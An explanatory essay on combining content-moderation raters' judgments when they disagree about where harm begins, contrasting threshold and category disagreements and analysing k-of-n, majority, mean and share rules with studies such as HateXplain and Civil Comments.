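# When raters disagree about where harm begins: how to combine different thresholds of severity

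## What it means to disagree about where harm begins

Social media companies ask people to judge whether posts are harmful, and so do researchers who train software to detect abuse. A rater is a person or an AI model that makes such judgments. Because raters disagree, companies and researchers often give each post to several raters and combine their answers into one decision. The best way to combine the answers depends on what the raters disagree about.

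Suppose Ana and Ben read two comments aimed at a stranger. One calls the stranger an idiot, and the other says nobody would miss them if they died. Ana and Ben agree that the remark about dying is far worse, and on why. But Ana would remove both comments, while Ben would leave "idiot" alone as ordinary rudeness. Now suppose Carla and Dev look at a cartoon that mocks a prophet. Carla thinks ridiculing what people hold sacred injures them, while Dev thinks blasphemy is not a harm of any kind, however crude the drawing.

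If Ben became a little less tolerant, he and Ana would make the same decision about every insult they saw. Dev could not come to agree with Carla by becoming less tolerant, because he rates the cartoon as no more harmful than a weather report. If he were intolerant enough to remove the cartoon, he would remove weather reports too.

An item's severity is how harmful it is, on a scale from harmless to extreme, regardless of who judges it. A flag is a rater's yes-or-no judgment that an item is harmful, and a rater's threshold, or line, is the lowest severity they flag. Ana has a low threshold and flags readily, so she is strict, while Ben has a higher threshold and is lenient. They have a threshold disagreement because they order items by severity in the same way but draw the line at different points. Carla and Dev have a category disagreement because they differ on which features make an item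 harmful, and so order items differently.

Research on harmful content does not always distinguish disagreement about which content is worse from disagreement about where harm begins. *A Taxonomy of Rater Disagreements* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2023) sorts the reasons raters disagree about toxic comments into four groups: differences among the raters, problems with the comments, unclear instructions, and randomness. It lists raters' "personal standards" for toxicity under individual differences, alongside their opinions and beliefs about the subject of the comment. It has no separate entry for raters who rank comments in the same order but set the threshold for toxicity at different points. That case is special for anyone combining judgments, because the raters disagree only about a single number, the threshold.

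### The threshold model

In the basic model, rater *i* flags an item when its severity *s* is at least the rater's threshold *t*ᵢ (*s* ≥ *t*ᵢ).

A lenient rater's flags are therefore a subset of a strict rater's. If Ben's threshold is higher than Ana's, any item severe enough for Ben to flag is severe enough for Ana to flag too. The converse also holds. If the raters' sets of flagged items all nest inside one another, their flags fit a single scale of severity with a threshold for each rater, even if nobody knows the severities beforehand. The number of flags on an item can serve as its severity. Each rater will have flagged exactly the items whose count reaches some number, and that number can serve as the rater's threshold.

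Economists rely on the same equivalence when they study judges, doctors and patent examiners who differ in leniency. They call the nesting condition monotonicity. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Hull and Kolesár (2025) explain in *Leniency Designs* that a result by Edward Vytlacil implies that monotonicity holds exactly when all the examiners rank patent applications in the same order and differ only in the cutoff they apply. Researchers who measure attitudes and abilities call the pattern a Guttman scale. *Towards Ordinal Data Science* (2023) illustrates it with students and exercises. If the record of who solved which exercises fits the pattern, it ranks both the exercises by difficulty and the students by ability. A record of who flagged which items can likewise rank the items by severity and the raters by strictness.

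Real data rarely fit this pattern perfectly. Patent examiners weigh usefulness, novelty and non-obviousness, and Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues think it likely that different examiners weigh them differently. Two such examiners can rank the same applications in different orders, which is the equivalent of a category disagreement. Mistakes also break the pattern. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues cite a study of radiologists in which differences in skill accounted for about 40% of the variation in leniency, so a person who looks strict may instead be worse at reading the evidence. In *Are strict judges always strict?* (BI Norwegian Business School, 2026), Henrik Sigstad summarizes his research on courts where several judges hear the same case. In up to half of the cases on which the judges disagreed, the supposedly stricter judge was the more lenient one.

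A less strict version of the model allows for some inconsistency in a rater's scores. *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues, 2025) assumes that each rater perceives severity in their own way, but that perceived severity never falls as true severity rises. It also assumes that the chance of a rater giving an item at least a certain score never falls as perceived severity rises. The one-line model is the extreme case, in which the chance of a flag jumps from zero to one at the threshold. The extreme case is enough for working out how different rules handle the same disagreement, and it is much easier to follow.

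### Five raters and three items

Five raters might have thresholds of 2, 4, 5, 6 and 9 on a severity scale from 0 to 10. Suppose they judge three items, with severities of 3, 5.5 and 8. Only the strictest rater flags the item at 3. Three raters, those with thresholds of 2, 4 and 5, flag the item at 5.5. Four raters flag the item at 8, all except the one with a threshold of 9.

The platform now needs an aggregation rule, a procedure that turns the panel's judgments into one label, score or threshold. Many of the rules in use are k-of-n rules, under which an item counts as harmful when at least *k* of the *n* raters flag it. If the platform removes whatever counts as harmful, the five possible rules, and a sixth that averages the thresholds, work out like this:

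| Rule | Where the line falls | Items removed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 (strictest rater) | 2 | 3, 5.5 and 8 |
| 2 of 5 | 4 | 5.5 and 8 |
| 3 of 5 (majority) | 5 | 5.5 and 8 |
| 4 of 5 | 6 | 8 |
| 5 of 5 (unanimity) | 9 | none |
| Mean threshold | 5.2 | 5.5 and 8 |

The raters and the items are the same in every row, and the outcome still runs from removing everything to removing nothing.

In the first five rows, the line falls at the *k*-th lowest threshold on the panel, as it does for any panel that fits the model. Each rater flags an item when its severity reaches their own threshold, so an item collects at least *k* flags exactly when its severity reaches the *k*-th lowest threshold. Someone who chooses "three flags out of five" therefore sets the line at the third-lowest threshold, even if nobody has asked the raters where their thresholds are.

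In social choice theory, the study of how groups turn individual judgments into collective ones, the counting rule is called a uniform quota rule, and the line it produces is called a quantile. *Complexity of Judgment Aggregation* (2014) defines a uniform quota rule as one that accepts a proposition when at least a fixed number of individuals accept it. A quantile is the point below which a given share of the thresholds lies. Dietrich and List (2026), in *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, define the *p*-quantile of *n* values as the one at position ⌈*pn*⌉ in ascending order, where the brackets mean rounding up. When *p* = *k*/*n*, that position is *k*, so a *k*-of-*n* rule on flags is the same as a quantile rule on thresholds. The strictest rater sets the line when *k* is 1, unanimity is required when *k* is *n*, and the median (here 5) is in the middle.

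However, a quantile picks out a rank on the panel, not a fixed severity. If someone with a threshold of 5.5 replaces the strictest rater, the majority line moves from 5 to 5.5, even though the rule is the same and no rater has changed their mind.

The mean threshold for this panel is 5.2, which falls between the third-lowest threshold and the fourth, and no fixed *k* reproduces it. Two more items, with severities of 5.1 and 5.4, would each draw flags from the same three raters, but a cutoff of 5.2 would keep the first and remove the second. Because counting flags cannot separate these items, a platform that uses the mean has to learn where the thresholds lie, not just how many of them an item passes.

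Averaging also makes sense only if the scale is not arbitrary, as Dietrich and List point out. If experts could measure earthquakes equally well on a linear or a logarithmic scale, the average of their estimates would depend on which they used. Severity of harm seems at least as vulnerable to this problem. Suppose someone relabels the panel's scale by squaring every number and dividing by ten, which preserves the order. The thresholds become 0.4, 1.6, 2.5, 3.6 and 8.1, with a mean of 3.24. The item that was at 5.5 moves to about 3.03, which is below the mean, so it is no longer removed. The median threshold moves from 5 to 2.5, which is the same point under its new label, and every k-of-n rule removes the same items as before.

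In *Calibrate, Don't Retrain*, Bisharat, Skees and colleagues (2026) studied 106,618 Instagram comments, each of which five crowdworkers had labelled as not cyberbullying, mild, moderate or severe. They counted a comment as cyberbullying if at least three of the five workers rated it mild or higher, and 11,310 comments met that standard. Of these, 9,553 had one severity level that was more popular than any other, but all five workers had chosen the same level for only 4.1% of those 9,553. The workers disagreed a great deal, but the dataset does not record which worker gave which label, so nobody can check whether the same people were strict every time.

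Smaller panels allow fewer rules for combining thresholds. For *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) collected three independent judgments on each of 540,000 tweets. With three raters, the combined threshold can only be the strictest, the middle or the most lenient of the three.

### Flags, scores and comparisons

What a platform can learn about its raters depends on what it asks them for. Flags are the easiest thing to request and the closest to the platform's decision. They carry information about thresholds, but a single flag shows only that the item is at or above the rater's threshold. The rater whose threshold is 2 would flag both the item at 8 and another at 9.5.

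In a comparison, raters say which of two items is worse. All five raters on the panel would answer every such question identically, putting 8 above 5.5 and 5.5 above 3. Comparisons therefore cannot reveal different thresholds, and a platform that collected nothing else would conclude that Ana and Ben agree about everything. Comparisons are good at exposing category disagreements, however, since Carla and Dev would answer differently if asked to compare the cartoon with a mild insult.

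When raters score items on a scale, their scores in principle record both the ordering of the items and the level of each. But people use scales differently. Mishra and colleagues list several habits, including favouring the extremes or the middle, and warn that some raters use only the ends of the scale. A 4 from one person may mean the same as a 2 from another. Measurement models with a parameter for each rater are meant to solve this problem.

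A cutoff turns each rater's score into a flag, so the *k*-of-*n* rule can be applied to scores too. At least *k* raters score an item at or above the cutoff exactly when its *k*-th highest score is at or above the cutoff. *Level-strategyproof Belief Aggregation Mechanisms* (2021) calls the rule that returns the *k*-th highest grade an order function. We count scores from the highest and thresholds from the lowest because a strict rater has a low threshold and gives high scores.

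*DisaBench* (Kim, Tanase and Mallon, 2026), a project on how language models harm people with disabilities, collected both scores and flags. Four raters with lived experience of disability scored 175 prompts for harmfulness from 1 to 5. The raters' median scores ranged from 2 to 4, yet they ranked the twelve categories of harm in almost the same order, with a correlation of 0.99. Scores show this pattern when raters disagree about thresholds. With a cutoff at 3, the rater whose median was 4 would flag more than half of the prompts, and the rater whose median was 2 would flag fewer than half. However, the correlation compares rankings of whole categories, so the raters could still disagree about many individual prompts.

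The project also had two raters judge each of 525 model responses as harmful or safe. Agreement averaged only 0.31 on a measure where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and it fell to 0.18 for responses that ignore a relevant disability and 0.09 for those that pity disabled people. Kim and colleagues take this as evidence that their raters disagree about what constitutes harm. They may be right, since people with different experiences of disability could have different ideas of what makes pity harmful. But two raters who rank responses in the same order of severity and set their thresholds far apart would also show low agreement on yes-or-no labels, so these figures alone cannot settle the question. Settling it requires tests that examine the pattern of the disagreement as well as its size.

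### Vertical and horizontal creep

The psychologist Nick Haslam drew a similar distinction for changes over time. He argued that concepts such as bullying, trauma and prejudice have broadened since the 1970s, a process he named concept creep. Vertical creep extends a concept to milder cases, and horizontal creep extends it to new kinds of case. McGrath and Haslam (2020), in *Development and validation of the Harm Concept Breadth Scale*, describe vertical creep as "lowering the threshold for identifying harm", which is almost exactly the difference between Ana and Ben.

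*Concept Creep and Psychiatrization* (Haslam, Tse and De Deyne, 2021) traces how the meaning of bullying expanded. In the 1970s, it meant aggression among children that was intentional, repeated and aimed at someone with less power. The concept then spread horizontally, to workplaces, shunning and online abuse, and vertically, to acts that were unintentional, happened only once, or targeted someone of equal or higher power. One kind of spread can occur without the other. The paper cites a meta-analysis of psychiatric diagnosis that found no general loosening of criteria between the 1980 and 2013 editions of the American diagnostic manual, and suggests that the invention of new disorders may have mattered more.

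The match with threshold and category disagreement is close but not exact, as the requirement that bullying be repeated shows. If repetition only makes bullying worse, someone who stops requiring it has lowered a threshold. If repetition is part of what bullying is, someone who requires it will rank weeks of mild teasing above one savage attack, while someone who doesn't will do the reverse, so they disagree about the order of cases. Whether two people have a threshold disagreement can therefore depend on which features they count towards severity and which they require before a case counts at all.

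McGrath and Haslam applied this historical idea to individuals. They gave people short stories, such as one about a saleswoman whose colleagues keep playing pranks on her after she has asked them to stop, and asked how far each was an example of bullying, mental disorder, prejudice or trauma. In their first study, of 350 Americans, people with a broad concept of one harm tended to have broad concepts of the others, with correlations between 0.29 and 0.47. So a person's readiness to see harm seems moderately consistent across topics. But they chose the stories to sample both vertical and horizontal expansion, and the total score adds the two together, so one person can score high by accepting mild cases of familiar harms and another by accepting unfamiliar kinds of harm.

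## How to tell a difference of threshold from a difference of category

The threshold model can be tested against data. If raters differ only in where they draw the line, a stricter rater should flag everything a more lenient one flags, and both should rank the items in the same order. On a graded scale, most of their disagreements should be between neighbouring grades. When they explain their labels, they should point to the same features of an item, even if one calls it harmful and the other doesn't.

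### Nested flags and matching rankings

Suppose Ana and Ben judge the same 100 comments. Ana flags 60 and Ben flags 10. If they differ only in threshold, all ten of Ben's comments are among Ana's 60. A pair of comments where Ana flags only the first and Ben flags only the second would be evidence against this. No shared order of severity can produce such a pair, because each comment would have to be worse than the other. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a sports fan who may find an insult to their own team toxic and an insult to the opposing team harmless. Two fans of rival teams would then flag opposite comments, though neither is stricter.

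The usual measures of agreement cannot detect crossings. Ana and Ben agree on 50 of the 100 comments, flagging ten and passing 40. Cohen's kappa, a common measure, subtracts the agreement expected by chance, which is 42 comments given how often each of them flags. Their kappa is therefore (50 − 42) / (100 − 42), or about 0.14, although they would rank every comment identically. Two raters who each flag 50 comments, with only 29 in common, would get a similar kappa, 0.16, but each would have flagged 21 comments that the other passed. A kappa near 0.15 is therefore compatible with either kind of disagreement.

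When raters give scores, the sign of a difference in threshold is that they rank items alike but one scores everything higher. Reversed rankings would rule this out. The four raters in DisaBench seem to fit the pattern, but their near-identical rankings were of whole harm categories, each containing between 10 and 32 prompts, and averages can hide reversals. If one rater scores two prompts 5 and 1, and another scores them 1 and 5, both average 3 even though they disagree about which prompt is worse.

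Other results from the project suggest that the raters disagreed about categories. Kim and colleagues report that each rater's highest-rated categories matched that rater's own experience of disability. This is hard to reconcile with near-identical rankings, because raters who rank categories alike should have the same ones at the top. On the yes-or-no labels, pairs of raters disagreed on 143 of the 525 responses. The rate of disagreement reached a third for responses about denying rights and for advice about disabled identity, while agreement was highest on physical harm and stereotyping. Different thresholds could still produce this pattern, along with the low agreement on pity, if most physical dangers are far above every rater's threshold and most pitying remarks fall between the raters' thresholds.

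A fifth rater, who had tested AI systems for failures but had not lived with a disability, settled the disputes and called 86 of the 143 responses safe. These ratings may reflect a lenient threshold, or a failure to recognize some kinds of harm. In one of the project's examples, a person with agoraphobia asks for everything that could go wrong outdoors and gets a complete list, which feeds the anxiety. Lowering the threshold of a rater who doesn't know that the list does damage would not help them see the harm.

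Checking for crossings would help here, but Kim and colleagues are withholding the individual labels to protect the raters' privacy.

### Splits between neighbouring grades

Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026), in *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, collected 82,256 harm ratings from 29 raters. The raters scored eight AI models' responses to 726 prompts written to draw out harmful answers, from 1 (not at all harmful) to 5 (extremely harmful). When raters differed, they most often differed by one step, usually between 1 and 2, and they almost never split between 1 and 5. Raters grading at random would have split between 1 and 5 about as often as between 1 and 2, because each grade from 2 to 5 accounted for between 7% and 9% of all ratings.

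The pattern rules out random grading but not smaller errors, because raters who share a threshold but apply it slightly inconsistently will also differ by one step. Larger differences, which Ford and colleagues found for the two models made by the French company Mistral, are harder to explain by threshold. The raters' thresholds would have to be far apart, and the same rater would have to be stricter each time. If the rater who gives the higher score on one response gives the lower score on the next, a difference of threshold can't explain the disagreement.

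Neighbouring grades can also differ in kind. *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (2025), which covers the first phase of the same project, reports that raters disagreed most often between levels 0 and 1. A 0 meant that the model had refused outright, and a 1 meant that it had given a harmless reply. When two raters split between these levels, they disagree about whether the model refused, and neither thinks it did any harm.

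### The HateXplain boundary study

*HateXplain* (Mathew, Saha and colleagues, 2020) presents a dataset of 20,148 posts from Twitter and Gab, a lightly moderated social network. Three crowdworkers labelled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal. If the majority considered a post hateful or offensive, raters also marked the words that justified the label. The dataset is therefore relevant to two of the signs, neighbouring grades and shared evidence.

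Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, argue that raters apply different thresholds for where hate begins. In the test set of about 1,900 posts, the three raters did not all agree on 950. On 405 of these, or 42.6%, every rater chose either "hate speech" or "offensive", and none chose "normal". If raters had picked labels at random, in roughly the proportions in which the labels occur, only about 18% of disputes would have been of this kind. The raters therefore disagreed between "hate speech" and "offensive" more often than chance would explain, and in those disputes they agreed that something was wrong with the post.

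Muhumuza and colleagues then trained three classifiers based on BERT, a language model. Model A learned from the majority label. Model B learned from the share of raters who chose each label, so a two-to-one split counted as 67% and 33%. Model C learned to predict the labels of 106 raters individually and averaged those predictions.

| Model | Agreed posts | Disputed posts | Hate/offensive splits |
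|---|---|---|---|
| A (majority label) | 80.1% | 57.9% | 59.5% |
| B (share of raters) | 80.2% | 57.7% | 60.5% |
| C (individual raters) | 82.6% | 54.5% | 55.3% |

All three models were much less accurate on disputed posts, and modelling the raters individually widened the gap. But when Model C was wrong on hate/offensive splits, its average confidence was only 0.50, compared with 0.71 for Model A. Muhumuza and colleagues conclude that better training cannot fix labels that hide a real disagreement, and that the problem has to be fixed when raters label the posts.

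That is a fair warning about majority labels, but we can learn little from the accuracy figures about why the raters disagreed. On a two-to-one split, a third of the panel rejected the majority label, so that label will be hard for a model to predict regardless of whether the raters differed in threshold or category or were careless. A better test would give each post one severity score and each rater a personal set of cutoffs, then check how well these predict each rater's labels on new posts. If a model that could learn each rater's tastes separately did no better, that would strongly support the threshold explanation. Model C had the components for this test, but averaging its predictions discarded the information about individual raters.

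The words raters marked provide more direct evidence. Muhumuza and colleagues measured overlap by dividing the number of words both raters marked by the number marked by at least one of them. If one rater marks five words and another marks four of the same five, the overlap is 0.8. Among pairs who chose different labels on the hate/offensive splits, 58.2% had an overlap above 0.5, and some marked identical words. Muhumuza and colleagues call the identical cases the cleanest sign of threshold disagreement, since both raters weigh the same evidence and reach different conclusions. They also argue that inattentive raters would not have marked the same words.

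The overlap may show less than this. Average overlap was 0.568 for pairs of raters who chose the same label and 0.586 for pairs who chose different labels, a difference well within chance. Overlap doesn't distinguish raters who agree from raters who disagree, and it may only show that the ugliest words in a short post are easy to find. The average post has 23 words, and raters marked between five and six of them.

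The way Mathew and colleagues collected the marks is a bigger problem. They say that raters did the marking in a later step, highlighting words that could justify the post's final class. A rater who had voted "offensive" on a post that the majority called hateful may therefore have been explaining the majority's label rather than their own. They add in a footnote that the person who marked a post was not always the one who had labelled it. Either practice would make raters with different labels appear to cite the same evidence.

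### Are "hate" and "offensive" two degrees or two kinds?

Even perfect records of what each rater marked would support the threshold reading only if hate speech is a more severe form of offensive speech. The dataset's labels come from *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language* (2017), in which Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues wanted to stop software from treating all offensive language as hate speech. They found that racist and homophobic tweets were more likely to be classed as hate speech, while sexist tweets were generally classed as offensive. If the labels differed only in severity, raters would class mild racism as offensive and severe misogyny as hate speech. The labels therefore seem to depend on whom a tweet attacks as well as how severe it is.

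HateXplain has a similar pattern. The groups most often targeted in its hateful posts are Africans, Muslims and Jews, and in its offensive posts they are women, Africans and gay people. The words that raters marked most often in hateful posts are racial and religious slurs, while those in offensive posts include a sexist insult and an insult about intellectual disability. This isn't conclusive, since the racist posts in the sample may have been nastier on average.

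There is also some evidence that the labels differ in degree. Raters disputed 67.9% of the posts whose final label was "offensive", compared with 50.5% of the hateful ones and 35.5% of the normal ones. If the three labels form a scale, the middle one should cause the most disputes, because it has a neighbour on each side. But "offensive" would also cause many disputes if it were a vague catch-all label.

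A category disagreement can look like a threshold disagreement. Suppose a post degrades women in crude terms, and two raters highlight the same insult. One thinks contempt for women is hate, just as contempt for Muslims is, while the other reserves the word for attacks on race and religion. The first labels the post "hate speech" and the second labels it "offensive". The overlap between their highlights is 1.0, but making the second rater stricter about insults in general would not make them agree.

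Sorting the disagreements by the group each post targets would help to separate the two explanations. If raters differ only in threshold, whoever is stricter about posts attacking women should also be stricter about posts attacking Muslims. If the stricter rater changes with the target, the raters disagree about what hate is. Muhumuza and colleagues also suggest replacing the two labels with a harm scale from 1 to 5 to see whether disagreement at the boundary shrinks. It might well shrink, but a single scale could also bring the ratings closer while raters still disagree about whether contempt for women is hate.

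A scale of this sort also assumes that harmfulness has one dimension. In *The Origin and Value of Disagreement Among Data Labelers*, Sang and Stanton (2021) collected 98 definitions of hate speech and used interviews and expert judgments to turn parts of them into a questionnaire, with separate questions about violence, insults to human dignity, slander and several other features. A rater who cares most about violence will rate a politely worded threat as more harmful than a degrading joke, while one who cares most about dignity may do the reverse. It is unclear how often this happens, because the study's 170 participants judged only one hateful post and one neutral one.

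### Sorting disagreements by cause

Another approach is to ask why raters disagreed on each disputed item. Sandri, Leonardelli and colleagues (2023), in *Why Don't You Do It Right?*, did this for 2,574 tweets on which five crowdworkers had disagreed about whether they were offensive. A trained linguist assigned each tweet a main cause. Subjectivity, which covers raters' identities, beliefs and backgrounds, accounted for 1,699 tweets, or 66%. Ambiguous wording accounted for 503, missing information for 360, and careless labelling for only 12. Carelessness was rare partly because the original team applied strict quality control when it collected the labels.

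Sandri and colleagues' subjectivity class mixes differences of threshold with differences of category. One subtype covers menacing language, such as a tweet telling someone they are going to jail. Raters differ in how sensitive they are to verbal violence, which sounds like a difference of threshold. Another subtype covers personal bias on divisive topics. Sandri and colleagues suspect that some Biden supporters passed attacks on Trump as inoffensive and that some Trump supporters did the same with attacks on Biden, in which case each group would flag tweets the other passed. The remaining subtype, swearing, could be either, because a rater who passes a swear word may find it mildly rude or may hear no insult in it.

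The linguist also had to infer the cause of each disagreement from the tweet, without asking the people who had disagreed. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on disagreement among raters, makes the related criticism that the scheme relies on inferring the rater's identity from the text. For example, if a tweet is about a divisive topic, personal bias becomes the likely explanation. When a second linguist sorted 200 of the tweets, the two agreed moderately, with a kappa of 0.59.

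The results also depend heavily on the material. *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations* (2023) applies the same scheme to posts that raters from different countries had labelled differently. Ambiguity was most common, at 44.3%, followed by subjectivity at 37.5%. Sarcasm was one source of difficulty, since raters may miss it when it relies on another culture's references. A rater who misses the sarcasm interprets the post differently, so we can't infer their threshold from the disagreement.

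In *ToxiREX* (Schouten, Markov and Vossen, 2026), raters re-examined their own disagreements. They had answered questions about what each of 47 English Reddit comments implied, such as whom it was about and whether it concerned a person's behaviour or character. All the raters had agreed on between 34% and 82% of the comments, depending on the question. After they corrected mistakes and set aside cases where different answers were equally right, the figure was at least 72% for every question. In one case where both answers were right, a comment linked the earthquakes in Turkey to divine punishment and also criticized President Erdoğan. One rater recorded the harm to Muslim Turks and another recorded the criticism of Erdoğan.

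This complicates the shared-evidence sign, because raters who cite different passages may each have picked one of several things wrong with a comment. Different citations therefore don't prove that the raters disagree about what is harmful. But Schouten and colleagues chose only comments on which the raters had already agreed about toxicity, which excluded the disputes where a difference of threshold would be easiest to see.

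### Why three raters per item are not enough

Muhumuza and colleagues acknowledge that, with three raters per post, they cannot separate real differences of threshold from noise. Suppose three raters share exactly the same threshold, but a post is so close to it that each has a one-in-five chance of misjudging which side it falls on. They will split two to one on 48% of such posts. Zhang and colleagues note that a single rater may give different answers when shown the same borderline comment twice. This kind of noise is concentrated near the threshold, where differences of threshold also appear.

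A single disagreement isn't enough to identify its cause, so the raters have to be compared over many items. If Ana is stricter than Ben, she will give the harsher rating in nearly all their disagreements. If they have the same threshold and make occasional mistakes, each will give the harsher rating about equally often. A difference of category can also make each rater harsher on some items, but these disagreements will cluster around certain topics and persist when the raters see the items again. Disagreements caused by mistakes mostly won't. Careless raters can still look lenient, though. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) finds that raters who contradict themselves more also rate content as less harmful.

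HateXplain has too little overlap between raters for most of these comparisons. Its 253 raters form 31,878 possible pairs, while three raters on each of 20,148 posts supply 60,444 pairings, so two raters share about two posts on average. Mathew and colleagues also chose the 253 from 621 candidates by testing whether they classified posts accurately, which may have removed people with unusual thresholds. Having the same people judge the same long list, with some items repeated, would help more than adding a few new raters to each post.

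When raters overlap enough, a statistical model can estimate how strict each one is and test that estimate. *VetScore* (2026) does this for ratings of how much harm claims in answers to veterinary questions could do. Agreement was only 0.467, where 1 is perfect, but the ordering of raters by strictness had a reliability of 0.99, so the differences in strictness are not noise. The analysis also includes fit statistics, which compare how erratic each rater's scores are with what the model predicts. A rater who ranks harms in a different order of severity should fit the model badly, even if they are reliably strict on average.

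Raters may also use the scale differently, so that one rater's 4 means the same as another's 2. This is harder to rule out, because the order of items stays the same and ranking data can't reveal the difference. It could explain the gap between the median scores in DisaBench. To check, a platform would have to ask its raters what they would remove, or have them score reference items whose severity it has already fixed.

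Many real disagreements will also be mixtures. Sandri and colleagues gave about 40% of their tweets more than one cause, most often subjectivity combined with missing information. Two raters can also differ in more than one way. If Ana is stricter about insults and Ben is stricter about threats, each will flag items in the whole list that the other doesn't, but within each topic the stricter rater will flag everything the other does and more. A platform that looked only at the whole list would find a category disagreement, but it could treat the case as two threshold disagreements and set a separate threshold for each topic.

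## The case for the average and the majority

Even when raters differ only in threshold, a platform has to make one decision about each post. The usual method is majority vote, and averaging the raters' scores is a similar method. The case for both is that random mistakes cancel out, every rater has an equal say, and the result is close to what an ordinary member of the public would decide.

### Majority flags, mean scores and shares

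People often use "average" for three different procedures. Under a majority rule, an item counts as harmful when more than half of the raters flag it, which sets the cutoff at the raters' median threshold. Under a mean-score rule, raters grade each item, and it counts as harmful when the average grade reaches a cutoff. Under a share rule, the result is the fraction of raters who flagged the item.

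The average and the majority can disagree about the same item. On the panel with thresholds of 2, 4, 5, 6 and 9, three of the five raters (60%) flag an item with a severity of 5.1, so the majority removes it. Suppose the raters instead give scores, and the cutoff for the mean is 5. Each rater gives a 5 to an item exactly at their own threshold, and one point more or less for each point of severity above or below it. Their scores are 8.1, 6.1, 5.1, 4.1 and 1.1. The mean is 4.9, so the item stays up.

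A rater with threshold *t* gives an item of severity *s* a score of *s* − *t* + 5. The mean score therefore reaches 5 exactly when *s* reaches the mean threshold, which is 5.2 on this panel. The mean threshold is higher than the median of 5 because the most lenient rater is far from the others. If that rater's threshold were 7 instead of 9, the mean would fall to 4.8 and the median would not change. People who think strong views should count for more may prefer the mean because it responds to extreme thresholds, but it also gives raters more influence if they exaggerate.

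Turning a share of raters into a decision takes a cutoff. Requiring more than 50% gives the majority rule, and other cutoffs give other *k*-of-*n* rules.

### Why random errors cancel

Suppose a comment is clearly over the line, and each of five raters has an 80% chance of noticing. If the raters err independently, at least three of them will be right 94% of the time. But majority voting lowers accuracy when most people miss a harm. If each rater has only a 40% chance of noticing, the majority will be right 32% of the time. *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026), a study of harmful posts about US elections, repeats the standard proviso that majority voting produces good labels if the raters are reasonably reliable.

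Averaging scores also reduces random error. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of raters, so the mean of five raters' scores has less than half the random error of a single rater's score. One extreme score hardly moves the median, but when errors follow a bell curve, a large panel needs about 57% more raters for its median to be as precise as its mean.

Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon (2016), in *Ex Machina*, measured how much pooling helps with real raters. For each of 8,000 Wikipedia comments, they collected 20 judgments of whether it was a personal attack. They then used some of the raters to predict the majority view of ten others, and found that most of the benefit came from the first few raters. On a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect, one rater scored 88.5, three scored 95.5, five 97.1 and ten 98.5.

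Votes among AI models can work in the same way. In *Schadenfreude in the Digital Public Sphere* (2026), three models that labelled Facebook comments were each between 84.0% and 87.5% accurate, and their majority vote was 96.0% accurate. On a yes-or-no question, the majority vote of three independent voters with that accuracy would be right between 93% and 96% of the time, so these models seem to have made largely different mistakes.

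Both studies used a majority of human raters as the right answer, so they show that a pool of raters is good at predicting what similar raters would say. Adding raters removes individual slips and the effect of who happened to be on the panel, but it can't remove a leniency that the whole pool shares. With enough raters, the majority's threshold approaches the pool's median threshold, whether or not that threshold is a good one.

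### Equal votes and the ordinary reader

Every *k*-of-*n* rule counts the raters equally. Majority rule also gives a flag and a pass the same weight, so it overrules as few raters as possible. When three of five raters flag an item, removing it overrules two raters and keeping it overrules three. Similarly, the median threshold minimizes the total distance from the raters' own thresholds. On the panel above, that total is 9 for a line at 5 and 10 for a line at 4 or 6.

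In the threshold model, the rater with the median threshold agrees with the majority of the panel about every item. Real raters rarely do. Balayn, Mavridis and colleagues (2018), in *Characterising and Mitigating Aggregation-Bias in Crowdsourced Toxicity Annotations*, examined 159,686 Wikipedia comments with ten labels each. After removing 50 suspected spammers, they found that only 0.09% of the workers, or about four people, had agreed with the majority every time. They conclude that majority labels do not represent most individuals.

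But perfect agreement is a demanding standard. The 4,301 workers labelled about 370 comments each on average, and someone who sided with the majority 99% of the time would have a 2% chance of doing so on all 370. The ten raters also changed from comment to comment, so even a typical person would sometimes have been outvoted by an unusually strict group. A better sign of the problem is that a model trained on majority labels was 76% accurate at predicting those labels, but 70% accurate at predicting individual workers' labels. Its predictions were most accurate for workers who usually sided with the majority.

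There may also be no typical reader. Bisharat and colleagues looked at a dataset on irony in which men labelled 32.3% of items ironic and women 30.4%, yet the majority of men and the majority of women disagreed on 26% of the items. Small groups would produce some of these disagreements by chance, but a difference in threshold can't explain many of them when the overall rates are so close. A pooled majority label matches the men's majority on some of these items and the women's on others, and it doesn't record which.

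Any claim about the public also depends on who the raters are. Wulczyn and colleagues say they knew little about their 4,053 crowdworkers, whose idea of a personal attack may have differed from that of Wikipedia's community.

### What a share of flags measures

The best-known example of a share rule is the Civil Comments dataset, which Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, built from online comment forums. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) describes 1.8 million comments that crowdworkers rated "Very Toxic", "Toxic", "Hard to Say" or "Not Toxic". A comment's toxicity value is the fraction of its raters who chose "Very Toxic" or "Toxic" (*Empirical Analysis of Multi-Task Learning for Reducing Model Bias*, 2019). Researchers usually treat a comment as toxic if its value is at least 0.5.

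Merging "toxic" and "very toxic" into one answer discards the raters' judgments of degree. If ten raters call a comment toxic, its value is 1.0. If nine call another comment very toxic and the tenth calls it not toxic, its value is 0.9, although it is probably the worse of the two. One comment in the dataset, "Who would read a book by a woman", has a value of 0.83. About five in six raters objected to it, but they may all have thought it only mildly toxic. The values are easy to misread as measures of severity. *Debiasing Personal Identities in Toxicity Classification* (2019), for example, describes 0.0 as not toxic and 1.0 as very toxic.

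The same confusion affects Perspective, Jigsaw's free tool for scoring toxicity. Its documentation, as quoted in a question on GitHub, says that "You are an idiot" may score 0.8 because eight out of ten people would perceive it as toxic. But the rubric in Bisharat and colleagues' cyberbullying study uses almost the same insult as its example of the mildest grade, so an insult that most people object to can still be mild.

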